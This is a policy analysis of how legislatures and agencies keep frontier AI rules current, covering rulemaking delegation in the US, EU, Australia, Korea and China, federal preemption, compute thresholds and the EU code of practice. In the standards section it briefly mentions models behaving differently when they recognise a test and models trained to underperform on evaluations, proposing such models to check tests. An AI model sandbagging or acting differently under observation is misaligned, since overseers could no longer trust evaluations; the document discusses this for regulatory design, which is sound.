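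The form of a report can change most freely. The bill requires a report to state the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary can require further information and prescribe formats by regulation. Every regulation under the bill must go through public notice and comment, so adding a box to a form this way would be needlessly slow. A technical standard could define the data fields, which would let authorities in different countries compare reports. Guidance could give examples of borderline events.

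### How four governments divide the work

New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to an office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas California's legislature removed a rulemaking power from SB 53 before passing it. Although the department is a financial regulator, it has relevant experience. Since 2017, its cybersecurity regulation has required banks and insurers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In 2023 the department amended that regulation, without needing a vote in the legislature, to add ransomware attacks to the events they must report and to require notice within 24 hours when they pay a ransom. But the RAISE office can only make rules that implement the Act, and a rule barring the release of dangerous models would be hard to defend because the Act sets no acceptable level of risk.

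Australia's plan of November 2026 would legally require companies to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change", according to Piper Alderman's summary. A new regulator would enforce the obligations, and the existing AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise as global standards evolve. The government calls the scheme the Australian AI Standards, although its core would be binding law rather than technical standards in the usual sense.

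This division keeps the people who know how to test models separate from those who decide whether to penalise a company. It also leaves a large gap, because "respond to" could mean that a company must comply with a new standard, or only that it must consider the standard and explain its decision. If it means comply, Parliament will need to decide whose standards count. A duty to follow whatever an international committee publishes next would give that committee power over Australian companies without any Australian official reviewing the text. The government defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. That definition cannot go out of date, but a company could not tell from it whether the law applied. Piper Alderman lists the definition, what counts as an incident and the size of the penalties among the open questions.

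South Korea's basic act on AI, a single general statute, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks over the life of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The act leaves that amount to a presidential decree, which set it at $10^{26}$ operations and which the government can amend without the National Assembly. The science ministry specifies how companies should comply. Applying the four questions would lead to a similar division. The act itself caps administrative fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Punishment belongs in the statute, but this cap is far too low to influence a frontier developer, and only the National Assembly can raise it.

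China has no general AI law. Instead, its internet regulator, often jointly with other ministries, has issued narrow measures covering recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media and generative AI services in 2023, and labels for AI-generated content in 2025. Separate measures let officials deal with a new product without reopening earlier rules. The regulator published its draft on generative AI in April 2023 and a softer final version in July. In early 2024, a national standards committee added technical detail, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing a model's output.

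China's 2023 measures, however, cover only services offered to the public there, so they do not reach a model that a company uses only internally. The speed of rulemaking also depends partly on weak outside checks, since Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's rules. A democracy that copied the measures' narrow scope could therefore not match all of that speed.

### What American and European law allow

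The U.S. Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how much of that power Congress can hand to others. The Supreme Court requires only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it last struck down a federal law for lacking one in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission charge telecommunications companies for a universal service fund without a fixed cap. The Court found that requiring the money to be "sufficient" for listed purposes gave the commission enough guidance. It also allowed a private company to help run the fund because the commission makes the final decisions.

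Both holdings matter for the FRONTIER bill. Its test of benefits against catastrophic risk probably gives the Under Secretary enough guidance, though the test may be hard to apply. The bill's use of private verifiers resembles the arrangement the Court upheld, since the Under Secretary can revoke their licences. The bill would be more open to legal challenge if regulations made a verifier's corrections compulsory and gave the developer no appeal to an official.

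For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Court said Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term. A court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

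Drafters can no longer rely on vague words to give an agency flexibility. The FRONTIER bill expressly requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", and a court would probably respect reasonable criteria. But if the Under Secretary and a developer disagreed about "loss of control", a court could adopt its own reading, and only Congress could then change it.

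Agencies cannot easily rely on old statutes to regulate frontier AI, because under the major questions doctrine they need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a licensing scheme for frontier models and concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation. Mark and Scher expect the scheme to survive most constitutional challenges and regard the constraints on agency rulemaking as its largest obstacle.

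Those constraints are mainly the procedural delays Dickinson describes. The Government Accountability Office studied sixteen federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. The FRONTIER bill allows 180 days for each of three sets of rules. An agency may skip the comment stage when it has good cause, but courts read that exception narrowly. It can also issue guidance quickly, though guidance is not binding.

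A statute can limit the damage from a late rule. Under the FRONTIER bill, large developers must hire a compliance auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not the regulations are ready. The very largest developers must retain a verifier, but that duty starts up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one. If the licensing rules are four years late, the duty will start four years late too. The statute would avoid this delay if it set fixed start dates and simple requirements that apply until the agency replaces them.

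EU law draws the line more explicitly. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission adopt delegated acts that supplement or amend its non-essential elements, but the essential elements must stay in the law itself. This distinction is close to the first of the four questions. Implementing acts, under Article 291, set uniform conditions for carrying out a law, and a committee of member-state officials usually supervises their adoption. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the computation threshold for systemic risk by delegated act and make a code of practice generally valid across the Union by implementing act.

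### Keeping delegated power under democratic control

Delegation lets unelected officials make rules with large consequences for companies and the public. This is a serious objection, particularly for frontier AI, where a technical choice about a test can decide whether a model reaches the market. Legislatures can limit the problem in several ways, some of which slow rulemaking more than others.

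The simplest safeguard is for the statute to state the purpose of each power and the factors that officials must consider. The FRONTIER bill lets the Under Secretary raise its coverage thresholds, but only to match them better to the developers and models that present catastrophic risk, and it requires a published review at least every two years. A court can check a decision against criteria like these.

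A legislature can also keep a veto over rules made under the statute. The AI Act gives the European Parliament and the Council three months, extendable by three, to block a delegated act, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them. In Australia, either house of Parliament can disallow most delegated rules. The US Congress cannot keep a veto in this form, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house alone may not cancel an executive decision. Under the Congressional Review Act, both houses can pass a resolution against a new rule, but the president must sign it or Congress must override a presidential veto.

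A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would reverse the default. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This gives legislators full control over which models are covered, but it also brings back the delay that delegation was meant to avoid, since the old definition would stay in force simply because Congress had not found time to vote. Giving Congress a fixed period in which to object would cause much less delay.

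Expiry dates suit the strongest powers. Under the FRONTIER bill, a provisional emergency order against a model lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce makes a new finding based on current facts. The developer can seek a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in federal court. Automatic expiry suits technical standards less well, because companies would have no agreed method once a standard lapsed. A compulsory review works better, with the old version in force in the meantime.

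Some people distrust the present executive too much to rely on any of this. Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill in autumn 2026. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock as saying that rulemaking power is very strong in the FRONTIER bill and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's. Bullock prefers the FRONTIER bill in this respect but accepts that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse such powers. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

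This is a reasonable precaution for emergency powers, as long as a judge can act within hours, but it is a weaker reason to remove rulemaking. An agency that makes general rules in public, after comment and subject to appeal, has less room to single out one company than an official with discretion over individual models. Removing rulemaking would also leave Congress to update the details. Saxena reports that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, who then split it into smaller bills with Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow".

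### Preemption raises the cost of getting this wrong

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It prevents states from responding when a federal rule goes out of date, so the whole country has to wait for the federal government to update the rule.

Trade groups and the FRONTIER bill's sponsors want one standard in place of fifty, and their concern about conflicting state rules is real. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*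 (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The small-business argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, because the heaviest duties fall on a few very large companies.

The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on their use in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *US Federal* adds that laws of general applicability would also survive, but that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois might not. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The three-year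 limit would at least have forced Congress to revisit the preemption, but at METR's older doubling time of seven months, the length of task that models can complete would double about five times in that period. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said on the panel Keith covered that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith's report places the three-year clause in the FRONTIER bill, but the clause comes from the earlier Great American AI Act draft.

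The FRONTIER bill's clause is narrower but permanent. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. "New" could mean only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

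If the clause does reach existing laws, state duties could lapse months before federal ones replace them. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not delay preemption, but it would give developers up to a year after enactment to publish federal safety frameworks and the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the reporting system. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* raises a related risk, that Congress might displace named state laws with a federal scheme that courts then strike down. To prevent both problems, Congress could preempt each state duty only while the matching federal duty is in force.

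The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC responded that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is guidance, and Congress should decide by statute whether states may legislate on AI at all, because that is a question of values.

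On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" in a summary of her revised bill, meaning that federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. A floor protects against federal delay better than an expiry date does, because a state can act as soon as it sees a problem. But it also leaves companies with more than one set of rules, and someone must decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state law requires reports within 24 hours but covers only two of the four federal events. Its deadline is stricter but it covers fewer events, so comparing the laws as a whole gives no clear answer. Congress would have to require a provision-by-provision comparison and say who makes it. The RAISE Act's option to follow federal guidance instead of the state's reporting rule would remove some of the duplication,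 because one report could satisfy both governments.

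## Keeping the definition of covered models and developers current

The definition of who must comply is usually the first part of a law to go out of date. It has to identify the most capable models using something companies can measure, and the relation between that measurement and a model's abilities changes every year. Errors in the definition also matter more than most, because none of the law's other duties apply to a model outside it. The EU and California use numerical thresholds, but Australia's planned definition gives companies nothing to measure.

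### What the numbers measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is a total, although official documents sometimes describe it wrongly as a number of operations per second. Engineers can estimate it before training starts with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about $10^{25}$ FLOP.

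*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk.

California's threshold is ten times higher, and the state adds a test of company size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or has started to, is a frontier developer and must publish a short transparency report and notify the state of critical incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

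The revenue test exempts small firms from the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would not need a framework, however capable its model. A company whose sales passed $500 million in March 2027 would not need one until January 2028.

The compute thresholds are rough proxies too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research finding identifies $10^{26}$ FLOP as the point where catastrophic risk begins. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same number, and most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

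### Cheaper training takes capable models below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that first took $C_0$ will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. At a threefold annual fall, what took $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years, barely above the EU line. At sixfold it takes about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$, well below it. In California the problem arises sooner. A model that only just reaches $10^{26}$ falls under SB 53, but a rival that matches it a few months later with slightly less compute does not.

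Nobody knows $r$ precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. At these rates, the compute needed for a capability that first took $10^{26}$ FLOP would fall to the EU line after about 27 months, with a range of 17 to 47 months.

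Later work has not settled the number. Ho and other colleagues compared models across many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and got higher estimates, broadly consistent with the earlier ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that the gain depends heavily on scale. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows as models get larger. Small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. A regulator therefore can't apply the same annual adjustment to every model. The 2024 estimate is also based on how well models predict text, so it is only an indirect guide to how fast the compute needed to help someone with a pathogen is falling.

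Distillation can make the fall sudden. A developer uses a large model to generate text, then trains a small model to imitate it. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the text takes about $10^{25}$ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text takes another $1.8 \times 10^{24}$. The small model is above the EU threshold if generating the text counts as training compute, but uses less than a fifth of the threshold if it doesn't.

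The preamble to the AI Act says that generating synthetic data counts toward training compute, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) have an annex on training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, under the guidelines, a more efficient variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did. That rule concerns the Act's lower tier of duties, not the systemic-risk tier. In California, the small model in the example is far below the threshold on either count.

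The training total also leaves out inference-time compute, the extra computation that newer models use while they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly would have fallen outside SB 1047. They add that dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model.

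Counting the computation used to train a model is also becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed training run that it had to restart, or an experimental technique that produced no improvement. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its computation might count as training, and the total would then be a poor measure of its capability. States could answer these questions differently, so two laws with the same computation threshold could cover different models.

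### Bigger budgets take ordinary models above it

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models will probably exceed any threshold set today, because developers keep training larger ones. Many less remarkable models will exceed it too, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many.

They began with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

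| Year | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by year's end | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are cumulative, while the last counts only each year's new models. Counting only new models, the median forecast is that about 32 will pass the EU threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028, compared with about 15 near the frontier each year.

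Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and the real counts fell inside every interval. This check offers limited support because they had built the model with data from the same years. Their database also leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, the worldwide total includes models that nobody offers in Europe, and image and video generators that may not be general-purpose. The forecast dates from April 2025, when there were about 30 known models above $10^{25}$ FLOP and two above $10^{26}$. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, still expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

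The two errors call for opposite corrections. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability as training takes less compute, but raise it to keep covering only the leading models as budgets grow. Article 51 directs the Commission to adjust its threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and those two developments can call for different adjustments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, while better hardware lets more companies afford a large training run.

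The right correction depends on the risk. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even when far better models exist, so the threshold should drop to keep covering models with that capability. For software vulnerabilities, covering only the leading models may make more sense. If defenders have already used the best models to find and repair flaws, a model that finds the same flaws a year later does less harm.

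### Ways to move the line

| Method | Brings in capable models below the line? | Releases ordinary models above it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the legislature | Yes | Yes | Slow |
| Annual recommendation (California) | If the legislature agrees | If the legislature agrees | Legislators can ignore it |
| Delegated act (EU) | By lowering the number | By raising the number | One number cannot do both |
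| Designation of single models (EU) | Yes | No | Needs evidence about each model |
| Threshold relative to the largest model | No | Yes | The largest run may be secret |
| Coverage by company | Yes, at covered companies | Yes, at small companies | Misses capable small developers |

California considered two ways to let officials change the scope and adopted neither. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to update the definition by regulation. Early versions of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's attorney general. In September 2025 the bill's backers removed that power to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped all duties for models below the compute threshold.

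SB 53 currently requires the California Department of Technology to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider other jurisdictions' standards. It may propose criteria based on what models can do, rather than on compute or revenue.

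This only partly follows the advice Governor Newsom had commissioned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended mechanisms for changing the threshold values and, if necessary, the metrics themselves. The department can study both but cannot change either. California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended on the first due date would normally start in January 2028 at the earliest. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, by then it would be a third of what it was when the department reported.

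The European Commission can change the threshold through the delegated acts described earlier, but it has not done so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission still had not committed to a change. The official text of 27 July 2026, which includes amendments to other parts of the Act, keeps the threshold at $10^{25}$, and no change has been publicly reported since.

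A fast procedure for changing the threshold is therefore of limited use when officials disagree about whether to raise or lower it. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising it to $10^{26}$ FLOP would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP when the Act became law in June 2024 takes only about $6 \times 10^{24}$ now. That is already below the current threshold, and raising the threshold would exclude more models of similar ability. The power to raise coverage thresholds in the federal FRONTIER bill would likewise reduce excess coverage but would not help cover capable models trained with less compute.

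The Commission moved faster on a less contested number, the approximate amount of compute that makes a model "general-purpose". The consultation draft of its guidelines suggested $10^{22}$ FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version of July 2025 set the figure at $10^{23}$, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, which reports that the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and possibly 126 more. The Commission could make this tenfold change within months because the number was set in guidance rather than law.

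The Commission can designate individual models as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's parameters, training data, estimated cost and benchmark results, and whether at least 10,000 registered business users rely on it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk.

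The EU threshold therefore mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. The provider of a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP must show that it does not belong in the class, while the Commission must show that a model below the threshold does. An outdated threshold is less harmful under this arrangement than in California, where $10^{26}$ is part of the definition and no official can make an exception. But to include a model below the EU threshold, the Commission needs evidence about a model whose developer has had no duty to assess it for systemic risk.

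A threshold can also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that identifies the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. This keeps the number of covered models fairly steady, which helps the regulator plan its staffing, but it also means that one company's decisions change another company's duties. If the largest model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold would be $5 \times 10^{25}$. If a developer then trained a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold would rise to $5 \times 10^{26}$, and a rival's next model, trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$, would no longer be covered even though it was no safer. The method also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which companies often don't disclose. It suits risks that depend on being ahead of everyone else, but is a poor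 fit for biological risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models do and is easier for legislators to follow. The law could also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, a disloyal employee or the way a company uses its models internally. A covered company could not escape its duties by releasing a small model or moving computation from training to use.

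A test based on research spending suits large developers. It also improves on SB 53's revenue test, because a laboratory with no sales still has to spend money on research. SB 53 considers a company's revenue only if the company has a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP, so it only appears to be company-based regulation.

Spending thresholds also go out of date. As training gets cheaper, a small company may be able to build for $50 million what once cost $1 billion. It could also remove the safeguards from a powerful model that someone else has published, for very little money. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may need to revise the trigger they propose, and they do not want it to be the only form of AI regulation. People would also argue over their sample definition,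 because it depends on whether research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of reaching roughly human levels of reasoning.

### When a fixed line is the better choice

A fixed compute threshold has advantages over all of these. A company can calculate whether it will cross the threshold before it spends anything on training, and can hire staff and plan its tests accordingly. Officials don't have to measure dangerous capabilities to find out whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, explain why defining scope by dangerous properties would be worse. Researchers disagree about how to measure such properties, which may emerge partway through training, and developers would have a reason not to look for them if finding them triggered regulation.

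Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A company can make a model do badly on a test, but it cannot easily hide a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. The company has more freedom in deciding which compute to count, as the distillation example shows. The counting rules therefore need as much care as the threshold, and they belong in a delegated rule or technical standard that officials can correct.

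These advantages are decisive when crossing the threshold triggers only light duties. Suppose a threshold wrongly catches 100 harmless models. If each one needs a notice that takes an employee two weeks, the industry wastes about four working years in total. If each needs a six-month assessment by five specialists, it wastes 250 working years, and many of those specialists would have been more useful studying dangerous models. Kumar and Manning describe compute as a first filter that shows which models deserve a closer look.

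A fixed threshold is also the better choice when the only alternative is an official with wide discretion and little expertise, or when the law will expire or face mandatory review before the threshold is far out of date. It is a poor choice for deciding which models may be sold, or when nobody has the power to extend the law to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

A legislature could combine several methods. It could set a low, fixed compute threshold for notifying the regulator, base the expensive duties on companies' research spending, and let an agency designate other models on published evidence. In practice, the Commission already concentrates on a small number of companies. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October 2026 that it had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć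 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

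## Writing the first technical standards

After a law defines which companies it covers, someone has to specify what they must do in enough detail for engineers to follow and inspectors to check. Standards for boilers or bridges mostly record methods that engineers already trust, but tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models have no comparable track record. Developers will keep releasing models while researchers improve the tests, so a first standard has to be useful now and easy to correct.

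### Six steps from a risk to a rule

Drafters start by choosing a risk, and a narrow one is easier to work with. Nobody can test a model for "misuse", but a laboratory can test whether it helps people without biology training to produce a pathogen. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess:

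- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Loss of control is especially hard to test for, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

The next step is to state the outcome and leave companies some choice of method, as the code's rules on protecting stored models do well. A signatory's defences must at least withstand attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start without any access to the company. The code also lists specific security measures, but a company may replace them with others that achieve the same objective. If AI tools make ten professionals as effective as fifty, the rule will require stronger defences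 without being amended.

Then the drafters choose evidence that would show the outcome. Suppose a standard calls for a laboratory trial in which one group of novices works with the model and another without it. If 10% of novices succeed unaided and 20% succeed with the model, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

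$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

A company that recruited only 20 people per group would detect this doubling about one time in seven. A standard that clears a model when the trial "finds no significant effect" would therefore reward companies for running small trials. The standard should instead require companies to show that any effect is below a stated size, which they can't do with a small trial. The EU code mentions sample size and statistical power, but only as examples of how a company might show that its results are sound.

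Where test results are scarce, drafters can ask experts which safeguards to include. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 measures. Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, so the feasibility ratings do little to help drafters choose between measures. Expert opinion can justify including a measure in a first draft, but it isn't evidence that the measure works.

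The fourth step is to set the level of detail. The chairs of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties it covers, so a regulator could settle many points by talking to them. The text still needs to specify some points, such as how many attempts testers make, how much computation they allow and whether they switch off the model's refusals, because results can't be compared otherwise. The test questions should stay confidential and easy to replace, since a developer could train a model on published ones.

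Drafters should try a standard on real models before it is adopted. They could ask two teams, working separately, to test a weak model, a strong model with and without safeguards, and a model trained to underperform on purpose. If the teams reach different results, the instructions are too vague. If the underperforming model passes, the draft needs a way to detect deliberate failure. Public consultation doesn't replace this trial, because people who comment on the wording don't usually run the tests.

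The last choice is what legal effect a standard should have. It can be advice, an accepted way to show compliance, a source of legal protection for companies that follow it, or an obligation. A standard based on a less reliable test should have a weaker legal effect. A bad test does limited harm as advice, but if passing it shielded a company from enforcement, the regulator would have to overcome the protection created by its own standard before it could act against a dangerous model.

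### Choosing an author

| Author | Speed | Expertise | Independence from developers | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body | Slow | Broad, but often stronger on management than on frontier testing | Mixed, because companies help write the text | Established procedures and public comment |
| Regulator-led code | About a year in the EU | High if scientists lead the drafting | Fairly high, though companies can refuse to sign | Wide consultation and official approval |
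| Company's own safety framework | Fast | Highest on its own models | None | Weak |
| Government technical institute | Fast if it has staff and access to models | High if it can recruit | High, but ministers can redirect it | Depends on its mandate |

The first EU standard written for the AI Act appeared 38 months after the Commission requested it, while the code of practice took 12 months. By the formula $L/(T+L)$ used earlier, a list of tests that goes out of date after 12 months would be outdated about three-quarters of the time if every correction took 38 months. Revisions are usually quicker than first editions, so the real figure should be lower. Even so, a formal committee is poorly suited to writing anything that changes yearly.

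Companies' frameworks are the natural starting point for a first standard, because the companies have tested the models and know which methods failed. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so a regulator can't compare two models by comparing the companies' conclusions.

A government institute can develop tests for AI models without also selling them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates models by agreement with developers and publishes guidance, but it can't make companies adopt its methods. Its direction also depends on the government of the day. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, yet the code's chairs praise it for recruiting experts from OpenAI,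 Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Different bodies can write the first technical standards in sequence. An institute could use what companies have learned to develop and try out tests, which a regulator could then adopt in a code. A formal standards body could later turn the parts that have stopped changing into an international standard.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, first author on the 2023 proposal *Frontier AI Regulation*. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, and the experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the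 code went through three drafts and missed its expected May 2025 release. It came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. Under it, a company worried about biological weapons would have to define measurable tiers of capability in its safety framework, including at least one beyond what its model can do now. The company would also have to estimate when the model will reach the next tier and describe the safeguards it would then need.

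Before release, a company must test its model with methods that are at least state of the art, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin in case, for example, the testing is weak or safeguards fail. Outside evaluators normally take part, and a company that uses none must justify this. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, although the office can allow up to 15 more working days for the full version if the company is acting in good faith.

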